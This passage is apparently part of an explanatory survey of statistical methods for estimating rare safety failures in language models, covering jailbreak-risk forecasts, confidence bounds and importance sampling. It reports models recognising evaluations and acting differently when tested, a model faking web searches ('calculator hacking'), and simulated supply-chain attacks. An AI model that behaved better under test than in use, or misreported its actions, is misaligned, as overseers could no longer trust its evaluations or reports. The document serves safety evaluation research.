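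In the table's example, a tester has run 1,000 prompts, and the fitted line passes through a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ at one prompt in 100 and 10⁻⁶ at one in 1,000. The scores for these two probabilities differ by 0.288, so each further tenfold increase in prompts adds 0.288 to the score.

| One prompt in | Score ψ | Failure probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.91 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
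| 1,000 | −2.63 | 1 in a million | Test |
| 10,000 | −2.34 | 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −2.05 | 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.76 | 1 in 340 | Forecast |

Each step multiplies the exponent by 0.75, from 8 to 6 to 4.5 and so on. The worst prompt in the test would almost never cause a failure, but the worst of a million prompts would cause one about every 340 times someone sent it.

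Small errors near the end of the test data grow as the forecast extends further beyond it. If the line had passed through 10⁻⁶·⁴ instead of 10⁻⁶ at one prompt in 1,000, a 2.5-fold difference, the forecast for one prompt in 100,000 would have been about 1 in 12,500, less than a fifth of the original forecast.

### How well the forecasts did

To test the method, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing to write 100,000 prompts for each substance, all meant to extract information about it. They divided the prompts into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 and large sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that represented real use. For aggregate risk, they drew prompts with replacement to simulate up to 500,000 uses. They forecast the results on the large sets for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and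 the base models of both, which had not been trained to act as assistants.

They compared the extreme-value forecast with a log-normal fit, which assumes that the scores of all test prompts follow a bell curve and extrapolates from the curve's mean and spread. Errors are on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Result | Extreme-value forecast | Log-normal fit |
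|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, mean absolute log error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query risk, share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Behaviour frequency, mean absolute log error | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Aggregate risk from 1,000 test prompts, mean absolute log error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The extreme-value forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but its mean error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. A developer who sees one forecast cannot tell which group it belongs to.

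Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they give developers false confidence, so the extreme-value method's tendency to overestimate is an advantage. But the researchers report that their simulated use was at most 1,000 times larger than the test. Forecasting for a billion prompts from a test of 1,000 would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million, far beyond what they checked.

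The main experiments also used calculated probabilities instead of a judge that reads sampled outputs. For worst-query and aggregate risk, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would write one particular sentence containing harmful information. This takes a single run of the model but misses every other wording of the same information. For behaviour frequency, they used the probability of a single key word in that sentence, given the words before it. This also takes little compute and gives larger probabilities, but it assumes that an attacker can write the start of the model's answer.

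A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled 100 to 500 outputs per prompt and counted those that contained the key word. The mean log error of the worst-query forecasts was only 0.17, a factor of 1.5. When no test prompt failed more than half the time but a later prompt did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. These results are better evidence for the approach, though a key word is still a crude measure, because an output can name an ingredient while refusing to help, or give useful instructions without the chosen word.

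Jones and colleagues also tested the method without an attacker. They generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer showed, for instance, a wish for more power. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing such an answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. When no test prompt had made the bad answer the likelier one, the errors were closer, at 0.14 and 0.18. They acknowledge that answers to multiple-choice questions may not show how a model behaves in open-ended work.

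### When the test lacks a kind of prompt

The forecast assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Even if they do, a small test can miss a rare kind of prompt that appears in large-scale use. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real users' chatbot prompts that had been labelled toxic. The failure probability was the chance that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest score for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

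This contrasts with the earlier result that only 34% of forecasts were too low. Jones and colleagues generated all the prompts for a substance from one instruction, so their small and large sets probably contained the same kinds of prompt, while real users' prompts are more varied. But the eleven models are small by current standards and an offensive first word is a narrow test, so the result does not show how often the forecast would be too low for other failures.

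Schwarzer and Niekum also split the forecast error for the highest score into parts:

forecast − true value ≈ T + C − G.

T is noise from the particular prompts in the test. With ten points and the usual estimate r/(m + 1), it pushes the forecast upwards on average, which may explain some of the overestimates that Jones and colleagues saw. C arises when the true curve bends away from the line, and it can have either sign. G is zero when the test contains every important kind of prompt. It is positive when a dangerous kind is missing, which makes the forecast too low.

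Measuring each prompt more precisely does not remove G. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes feeding such measurements into the forecast, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes its own extreme-value forecast from more efficient estimates. Both methods can improve the points on the line, but neither can supply points for prompts the tester never drew.

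Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead, by training it until its failures on rare prompts follow the line extrapolated from common ones. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. The work also shows that a predictable model can still be unsafe. When they trained without a safeguard against raising risk and with a fixed division into test and use, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of leaking a password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

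Forecasts of aggregate risk can also be wrong when users adapt. The calculation counts each sampled prompt once, so if people start sharing a prompt that works, like the poison prompt posted online, the forecast will be too low even if the forecast of worst-query risk is right. Attackers who improve the prompt create a further problem, because they send prompts from a distribution that the test never covered. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt.

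### Models that recognise a test

Even if the test prompts are representative, the forecast may be wrong if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. A model might fail once in 10,000 requests that it takes to be real, but once in a million that it takes to be tests. Even a perfect measurement of the second rate would then underestimate the failure rate in use by a factor of 100, and a larger test would not help. The forecast can also be too high, since a model may misbehave in a test because it infers that its actions have no consequences.

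Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reviews several measurements of it from 2025. Needham and colleagues asked nine models to classify 1,000 transcripts as tests or real use. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' transcripts. In Apollo Research's tests of scheming, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

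Li and colleagues then tested 12 models on 746 newer transcripts, using up to five questions per model, chosen to best bring out its ability. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company scored highest. These scores may partly reflect writing style, because which model wrote a real-use transcript explained about 11% of the variation in those transcripts' ratings.

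They treat the scores as an upper limit on how well a model would recognise tests without being asked. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, or may do so and still behave as usual. AUROC therefore gives reason to suspect that a failure rate is off, but it can't be used to estimate by how much.

The problem has become more pressing with GPT-6 Astra. The publication Transformer reports that references to being evaluated appeared much more often in Astra's reasoning than in GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that Apollo Research considered its tests of Astra less informative as a result.

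### Failure rates in real traffic

Developers can reduce both the mismatch and models' recognition of tests by starting from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the share of bad replies as their forecast. After the release, they ran the same checks on real ChatGPT traffic. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

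In this test, GPT-5.2 could hardly tell the simulation from real use. The table shows how often it classified its own transcripts as tests when asked, and how often it reasoned during the task about how people would grade or monitor it.

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoned about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.12% | 0.076% |
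| Tests of scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| AIME, a mathematics test | 99.93% | 1.46% |

The mathematics test shows why the two columns need to be separate. The model could recognise the test almost every time, but it rarely reasoned about the grading while solving the problems.

Across three releases, most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For types of content that OpenAI prohibits, the simulation correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases where it changed by at least half, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming every rate would match the previous model's, though it was more accurate for the categories whose rates changed substantially.

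The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the measured rate was 35.2. Over ten million replies, that is 3,520 cases instead of 170. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software, including the tools available to the model. They estimate that if the simulation had matched the real software and tools exactly, the largest error for any category would have been about a factor of 2.5.

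Changes in use are also still a problem. For many misbehaviours, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt may have caused some of the weekly variation. The study also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and requests from other companies' software, so its rates cover only part of OpenAI's traffic.

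OpenAI has since used simulation in a release decision. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This result supports a comparison of the two models on this kind of work, but it provides little evidence about a failure that occurs once in a million tasks, which would have only about a 5% chance of appearing in the simulation.

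Williams and colleagues give a similar example, a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would miss it about 90% of the time, yet a service with a billion conversations would produce about 100 such failures. Jones and colleagues' forecast is meant for failures this rare, and a developer could apply it to prompts from real traffic. The developer would need a failure probability for each prompt instead of a verdict on one reply, and the forecast could still be too low if the sample lacked the kind of conversation that leads to the catastrophe. Jones and colleagues also suggest that developers keep measuring after release, so they can update the line as new prompts arrive and estimate how much longer the risk will stay low.

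## What a finite sample of outputs can show

A test without failures puts an upper limit on a system's plausible failure rate, but does not prove that the system never fails. More independent trials make this limit tighter. The number of trials needed depends on the verdict, because a claim about the average prompt requires a different sample from a claim about the worst prompt.

### The bound from zero failures

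Suppose a tester draws n new prompts from the prompt distribution and samples one output for each, and the judge accepts them all. If the average failure probability is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The tester can rule out every p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The largest value left is the 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A model that passes all 520 could still fail 0.57% of the time, or about once in 174 requests. After 300 clean trials the limit is 1%, and showing that a model fails at most once in a million requests takes about three million clean trials.

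The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If a system fails 1% of the time, about 5% of testers who run 300 trials will see no failures and wrongly conclude that the rate is below 1%. The 95% is not the probability that a particular system's rate is below the limit, which also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

One failure in 300 trials raises the limit to 1.57%. A tester who wants to claim a rate below 1% despite one failure needs 473 trials and must choose that number in advance. Someone who plans 299 trials and extends the test to 473 only after seeing a failure gets two chances to pass. A system with a true failure rate of 1% would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Kaur recommends that developers publish their decision criteria before testing, which would prevent such extensions.

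The same reasoning gives the number of outputs that each kind of verdict needs if none of them fails.

| Verdict | Clean outputs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Universal: no possible output fails | No number of samples is enough |
| Average pass rate of at least 99% | 299, each from a new prompt |
| Average pass rate of at least 99.9% | 2,995, each from a new prompt |
| Pass^10 of at least 99% | 2,990, ten from each of 299 new prompts |
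| Worst-prompt acceptance of at least 99% over 100 stated prompts | 29,900, with 299 from each prompt |
| At most a 10% chance of any failure in a million uses | About 28 million, each from a new prompt |

The worst-prompt verdict needs no correction for testing 100 prompts at once, because if even one prompt fails more than 1% of the time, the chance that all 299 of its outputs pass is below 5%.

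Comparing the failure rates of two systems takes more trials than setting a limit on the failure rate of one. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With the prompts in AdvBench, the chance is only 22.6%. These figures assume a separate sample for each model. Testing both models on the same prompts can reduce the number needed, because differences in prompt difficulty then partly cancel out.

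### Intervals and certificates

When some outputs fail, the Clopper–Pearson interval replaces the zero-failure bound. For k failures in n independent trials, the lower end of the 95% interval is the failure probability at which k or more failures would occur 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the failure probability at which k or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time. For any sample size, the interval contains the true failure probability in at least 95% of tests.

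Kaur applies this interval to a result Anthropic published for Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts led to a harmful response. The interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. The more familiar method of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 0.03% to 2.41%, which understates how high the rate could be. When there are no failures, that method gives an interval of zero width.

Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, use the Clopper–Pearson interval to certify systems. Lumos is a programming language for describing a prompt distribution and the behaviour that a system should show on it. In one example, the tester supplies a network of harmful questions, with links between those that are close in meaning. The program then works as follows:

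1. It picks a question at random, then a linked question, then a third linked to the second.
2. It puts the three questions to the model as one conversation.
3. A judge checks all three replies, and the conversation passes only if every reply is safe.
4. The program repeats this n times from the same starting state and computes the interval from the number of passes.

The three replies depend on one another because the model sees the earlier part of the conversation. The interval is still valid because each whole conversation counts as one trial, and separate conversations are independent. Chaudhary and colleagues also require that any judge or other tool the program calls keep no memory between runs and behave the same way throughout the test. A judge that stored earlier answers, for instance, could make the result of one trial depend on earlier trials.

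The resulting certificates can also show that a system is bad, which usually takes far fewer trials than showing that it is good. After ten failures in 20 trials, the 95% interval for the failure rate lies entirely above 27%. Chaudhary and colleagues report, with 95% confidence, that Qwen3-4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under their adversarial prompts. They also found that Qwen-VL, a model that takes images as input, gave safe answers at most 10% of the time in driving scenarios with a right turn in the rain.

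A certificate holds only for the distribution in the program, so the second result doesn't describe how Qwen-VL handles left turns in dry weather. A benchmark result likewise holds only for the distribution its prompts represent. Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use, and benchmark prompts may be closer to what attackers send.

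A clean test limits the failure rate in real use only if the tester assumes a limit on how much the distribution of prompts in use differs from the one in the test. For example, if no prompt is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the test. AdvBench's limit of 0.57% would then become 5.7%.

### Repeated runs are not new prompts

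Testers often sample several outputs per prompt, but outputs that share a prompt are not independent. If the prompt is easy, for example, they will probably all pass. Sampling ten outputs for each of 300 prompts therefore does not justify using n = 3,000 in the formulas above.

Milletarì and Kundu work out how much the repeats contribute. For M prompts drawn independently, with m outputs each, the variance of the observed pass rate is

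V/M + W/(M × m).

In Wang's decomposition, V is the data variance, which comes from differences between prompts, and W is the prediction variance, which comes from sampling outputs. Only adding new prompts shrinks both terms.

In a simulation, Milletarì and Kundu gave 20 tasks random success probabilities between 0 and 1 and ran each task 20 times. The average success rate was 48%. The correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points, but treating the 400 runs as independent gave 2.5. The 95% interval should therefore extend about 14 points either side of the average, but the mistaken standard error gives only about five. Running each task 100 times shrank the mistaken standard error further, while the correct one stayed close to the minimum possible with only 20 tasks.

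Survey statisticians express the same loss as a design effect. Let r be the share of the total variance that lies between prompts, V/(V + W), which is also the correlation between two outputs from the same prompt. The variance is then

1 + (m − 1)r

times what it would be with M × m independent trials. With ten outputs per prompt and r = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 3,000 outputs are worth about 545 independent trials. Even unlimited repeats of the 300 prompts would never be worth more than 300/r, or 600.

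The value of r depends on how unevenly failures are spread across prompts, as systems A and B from the beginning show. B fails equally often on every prompt, so r is zero and repeating a prompt is as informative as trying a new one. A's failures cluster on certain prompts, so its r is about 0.42 and its 3,000 outputs are only as informative as about 625 independent trials.

AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out simulated supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of runs, across 100 scenarios with five runs each. If the 500 runs were independent, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. If runs of the same scenario were correlated at r = 0.5, an assumed value, it would be about seven. The difference from GPT-5.6 Sol's 6.3% is far too large to be sampling noise, but a five-point gap between two models could easily be noise.

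For a test with no failures, the design effect is only a rough guide. Kaur warns against putting the reduced number of trials into the Clopper–Pearson formula and recommends modelling the correlation directly, for example by assuming failure probabilities follow a Beta distribution. The table shows how much the upper limit depends on this choice when 300 prompts with ten outputs each produce no failures.

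| Assumption | 95% upper limit on the average failure probability |
|---|---|
| All 3,000 outputs are independent | 0.10% |
| Failure probabilities follow a Beta distribution with r = 0.5 | 0.34% |
| The test is worth 545 independent trials | 0.55% |
| Every prompt either always fails or never does | 0.99% |

A tester who has seen no failures can't estimate r from the data, so they have to choose between these rows using judgement or earlier tests. The last row is the safest because it requires only that the prompts be independent. It gives the same limit as one output per prompt.

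The prompts may not be independent either, since benchmarks often contain many prompts written from one template. Kaur calculates a design effect of 3.4 for a benchmark with families of 25 similar prompts and a correlation of only 0.1 within each family. With that design effect, AdvBench's 520 prompts would give about as much information as 153 independent ones.

### What shallow tests miss

Repeating a prompt adds little to an estimate of the average, but it is essential for finding the prompts on which a system sometimes fails. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports a test with unusually many repeats. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests to five open models, without trying to trick the models into answering. They took one output per request by greedy decoding, then sampled 10,000 outputs per request at temperature 1. An automatic judge scored each output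 from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

| Model | Harmful answer under greedy decoding | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% of requests |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With one output per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B both look safe, and their results differ by only about four requests. With 10,000 outputs per request, the results differ widely.

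The last column is a poor measure of how often the models fail, because a request counts the same whether one of its 10,000 outputs was harmful or all of them were. The two columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of samples, so repeated sampling may not account for the whole increase. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests at least once, even if every output were harmless. But if the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, false alarms cannot explain all of Llama-3.1-8B's result unless the judge errs more often on Llama's style of answer.

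Broadwater (2026) concludes in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* that a few dozen samples per prompt are enough. The method, APST, is adapted from how engineers stress electronic parts until they fail. It sends the same prompts to a model many times, at one or more temperatures, and estimates how often the outputs fail. Broadwater tested GPT-4o and three smaller models on about 90 prompts from a safety benchmark, with up to 100 outputs per prompt. Sampling more than about 20 to 50 outputs per prompt did little to improve the estimates.

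*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), a conference paper on the same method, gives a similar figure and shows that three outputs per prompt can miss failures. In 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model, none of the three outputs failed, but when more outputs were sampled, many of these prompts failed some of the time.

The recommendation of 20 to 50 samples is compatible with the finding that some failures take thousands of samples to appear, because the two concern failures of different frequency. In Broadwater's calibration tests, 5.5% to 7.6% of outputs failed. At a rate of 5.5%, the standard error for a single prompt is about five percentage points after 20 samples, three after 50 and two after 100, so the gains from further sampling become small. But for a prompt with a failure probability of 0.001, 50 samples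 show no failures 95% of the time. The estimated failure rate then stays at zero throughout, so it looks stable even though it is wrong.

The table gives the chance that a tester sees no failures at all on one prompt.

| Failure probability | 5 outputs | 50 outputs | 150 outputs | 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 77% | 8% | 0.05% | Practically zero |
| 0.01 | 95% | 61% | 22% | Practically zero |
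| 0.001 | 99.5% | 95% | 86% | 0.005% |
| 0.0001 | 99.95% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 37% |

A stopping rule based on stability therefore works only for common failures. Testers who care about a failure probability of 0.001 have to base the number of samples on that probability, and they need about 3,000 per prompt for 95% confidence. That is a strong reason to look for methods that need fewer samples, such as importance sampling.

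The conference paper also states that shallow testing systematically underestimates the risk. Shallow testing does underestimate the number of prompts that can fail, but not the average failure rate, because the share of failures in a random sample is correct on average at any depth. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, later demonstrated the difference by running each of 5,694 benchmark prompts five times, and then 150 times in a separate test.

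| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that failed, 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Outputs that failed, 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one failure in 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with at least one failure in 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |

The 150 additional runs per prompt were of little use to someone who judges the system by its average pass rate. But a developer who wants to fix every prompt that can fail would have missed about half of Qwen's failing prompts and more than two thirds of Gemma's by using only the shallow test. Even 150 runs miss most prompts whose failure probability is 0.001 or less.

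### Choosing which prompts to retest

Running every prompt thousands of times takes a lot of compute, so Broadwater and Broadwater looked for a way to focus the extra runs on the prompts most likely to fail. They trained a program to predict failures from the text of a prompt, using only the results of the first five runs. The program then ranked the prompts that had passed all five. To keep it from relying on memorised similar prompts, they scored each prompt with a version trained on requests with other aims.

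Qwen did not fail on 4,923 prompts in the first five runs, but it failed at least once on 790 of them in the later 150 runs. The top tenth of the ranking, 493 prompts, contained 201 of those 790 (25.4%), while a random choice of 493 would have contained about 79. For Gemma, the top tenth contained 18.7% of such prompts, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

Much of the benefit came from the fact that prompts similar to known failures are more likely to fail. A tester can use this fact without training a program. Ranking the prompts by their average similarity to the five most similar failed prompts found 2.4 times as many of Qwen's hidden failures as choosing at random, compared with 2.5 times for the trained program. For Gemma, the ranking found 1.7 times as many and the trained program found 1.9 times as many.

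About three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures lay outside the top tenth of the ranking, so a low rank is weak evidence that a prompt is safe. Broadwater and Broadwater likewise write that "discovery efficiency is not safety certification". The failure rate among the retested prompts also can't estimate the rate for the whole system, because the tester picked prompts that looked risky. A sensible design would use one random sample to estimate the average failure rate and the remaining tests on suspicious prompts. Ranking by similarity to known failures may also steer testers away from kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet.

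### Failure rates that testing cannot reach

In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and separately Ricky Butler and George Finelli, argued that testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates expected of software in critical systems such as flight controls. By the zero-failure bound, an engineer would need about three billion hours of operation without a failure to support a claim of at most one failure in a billion hours. That would take about 340,000 years on one machine, or 340 years with 1,000 copies running in parallel.

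A Bayesian calculation, which starts from a probability for each possible failure rate and updates it with the test results, gives a similar answer. Suppose the tester initially regards every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials, the chance that the next n will also be clean is

(n + 1)/(2n + 1),

which is just over one half. A system that has handled a million test conversations without a failure would therefore have about an even chance of failing somewhere in the next million.

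Few testers start from such complete ignorance, and the Bayesian reply to the pessimists is that other evidence can supplement the test. If the record of earlier versions were equivalent to nine million clean trials, the chance of another clean million after this test would be 91% instead of 50%. This reasoning depends on the old record applying to the new system. It largely does for a bridge built to a familiar design, but the assumption is risky for language models because a new model can behave very differently from its predecessor, as AISI found with Astra and Sol.

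Kaur uses a simpler Bayesian comparison to show where testing stops being useful. Take two hypotheses, that the failure rate is p and that it is half of p. After n clean trials, the odds in favour of the higher rate are

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n

times what they were before. With AdvBench's 520 prompts and p = 1%, this factor is 0.07, so someone who started at 50% for the higher rate would end at about 7%. With p = 0.1% the factor is 0.77, and the same person would end at 44%, having learned very little. The table shows how many clean trials it takes to reduce the odds by a given factor.

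| Reduction in the odds | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Testing must reduce the odds that a system is unsafe by a factor equal to the prior odds multiplied by how many times worse an unsafe release is than an unnecessary delay. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad and the prior odds are even, the odds must fall by a factor of 100, which takes 92,097 clean trials for p = 0.01%. If earlier evidence had already cut the odds tenfold, to 1 to 10, the remaining factor of 10 would still take 46,049 clean trials, half as many.

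With 2,100 prompts, the largest of the eight benchmarks that Kaur reviewed can provide strong evidence about failure rates near 1% but almost none about rates near 0.01%. Kaur argues that for rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, no benchmark of feasible size can even halve the odds. That conclusion depends on Kaur's assumed ceiling of 100,000 independent trials. OpenAI's simulations of deployment covered about 1.3 million conversations over four releases, so the ceiling is too low for a large developer with automatic judges, though it may be realistic for tests that need an expert to grade every answer. A higher ceiling would let developers test for proportionally rarer failures, but these would still be far more common than one in a billion.

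The effect of a single failure in 520 trials depends on the higher rate, p. If p is 0.1%, the failure multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54. If p is 1%, it divides them by almost seven, because the higher rate would have produced about five failures. A single failure can therefore count in favour of a system under the average rule, even though it settles the universal verdict against the system.

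Ordinary benchmark prompts provide little evidence about rare failures because even an unsafe system passes nearly all of them. A skilled team of attackers can provide more. In Kaur's illustrative figures, a team's full campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts do in the comparison with p = 0.1%. A high attack success rate does not by itself make an attack a good test, because if the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable systems, its failure would cut the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

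The campaign counts as one trial, even if the attackers send a hundred prompts, because they choose each prompt after seeing the previous replies. To estimate how often the campaign would succeed against an unsafe system, the team has to try it on a model known to have the dangerous ability. If the system under test behaves better because it recognises the campaign as a test, the success rate estimated from the known model will be too high, and a failed campaign will be weaker evidence of safety than that rate suggests.

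## Estimating failures too rare to observe directly

Plain sampling becomes very expensive when failures are rare. If a tester runs a prompt n times and counts the failures, the relative standard error of the estimated failure probability p is about

1 / √(n × p).

Estimating a failure probability p with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100/p samples, or a million outputs for a prompt that fails once in 10,000 runs. A tester who samples only 500 outputs from that prompt will see no failures 95% of the time. If any failures do appear, the estimated rate will be at least 0.2%, which is 20 times the true rate.

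Physicists and chemists face the same problem when they simulate rare events such as protein folding. They make the event more common in the simulation and then correct the result for that change. Several groups have recently adapted these methods to language models.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling uses a second model that fails more often than the one under test. Write P(o given i) for the probability that the tested model gives output o to prompt i, and Q(o given i) for the second model's probability. The tester draws k outputs from the second model, runs the judge on each and computes

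estimate of f(i) = (1/k) × Σ [P(o given i) / Q(o given i)] × (1 − J(i, o)),

where the sum runs over the k outputs and True counts as 1. Accepted outputs add nothing. Each rejected output counts by its weight, P/Q, so an answer that the second model gives 1,000 times as often as the tested model counts as a thousandth of a failure.

The estimate is unbiased. Each draw yields a given rejected output o with probability Q, and o then contributes P/Q, so its average contribution is Q × P/Q = P. Summing P over all rejected outputs gives f(i). This requires only that the second model can produce every rejected output that the tested model can produce.

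Suppose a model can answer a prompt with a refusal or with one of two harmful answers, A and B, and has a failure probability of 0.01%. The table compares it with two other hypothetical models.

| Answer | Tested model | Well-matched second model | Poorly matched second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.99% | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful answer A | 0.008% | 40% | 49.9999% |
| Harmful answer B | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0001% |

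With the well-matched model, both harmful answers have a weight of 0.0002. About half the draws are harmful, and 100 draws are enough for a relative standard error of 10%, compared with a million for plain sampling.

With the poorly matched model, A has a weight of 0.00016 and B has a weight of 20. If the tester makes 1,000 draws, there is a 99.9% chance that B never appears. The estimate is then about 0.008%, and because the draws vary little, its calculated standard error is only about 3% of the estimate. If B does appear, the estimate jumps to about 2%, which is 200 times too high. The estimates still average out to the true value over many such tests, but this doesn't help a tester who runs only one.

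The variance of the estimate is

(1/k) × (Σ P² / Q − f(i)²), with the sum running over all rejected outputs.

It becomes very large when Q is tiny for a failure that the tested model produces comparatively often, as with B. The ideal second model would produce only rejected outputs, in the same relative proportions as the tested model. Every weight would then equal f(i), so a single draw would give the exact answer. Evaluators generally can't sample from this ideal model, so they try to approximate it.

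Long answers make this harder, because an answer's weight is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the tested model is 5% more likely than the second model to choose each token, a 200-token answer has a weight of 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000.

### A second model made from the first

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies importance sampling to the 313 harmful requests for which its researchers also sampled 10,000 outputs each. They make the second model by activation steering, which requires no training. It changes the numbers a model computes internally, in this case to weaken the model's tendency to refuse.

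Stronger steering produces more harmful answers but also makes the weights vary more, because it moves the steered model further from the original. Two other settings bring the models closer together. One mixes the steered model's token probabilities with the original's. The other switches back to the original model after a set number of tokens, so later tokens don't affect the weight. With equal mixing, no token's ratio can exceed 2, so if the original model takes over after ten tokens, no weight can exceed 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

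The researchers choose the three settings with the cross-entropy method, a standard technique in rare-event estimation:

1. They draw outputs for a tenth of the requests, using many random combinations of settings.
2. They weight each rejected output by the ratio of its probability under the tested model to its probability under this assortment. The weighted outputs stand in for those of the ideal second model.
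3. They pick the combination of settings that gives these outputs the highest weighted average log-probability, and use it for every request.

They tested the method on five open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4. For most requests, 1,000 outputs from the second model gave about the same estimate as 10,000 from the original. They report that the method matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and estimates probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 outputs.

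They also estimated how often two of the models flattered the user or invented facts when answering harmless but leading questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behavior.

The reference estimates are too imprecise to check the method on very rare failures. A prompt that fails once in 10,000 runs produces one failure on average in the reference sample. After a single failure, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800.

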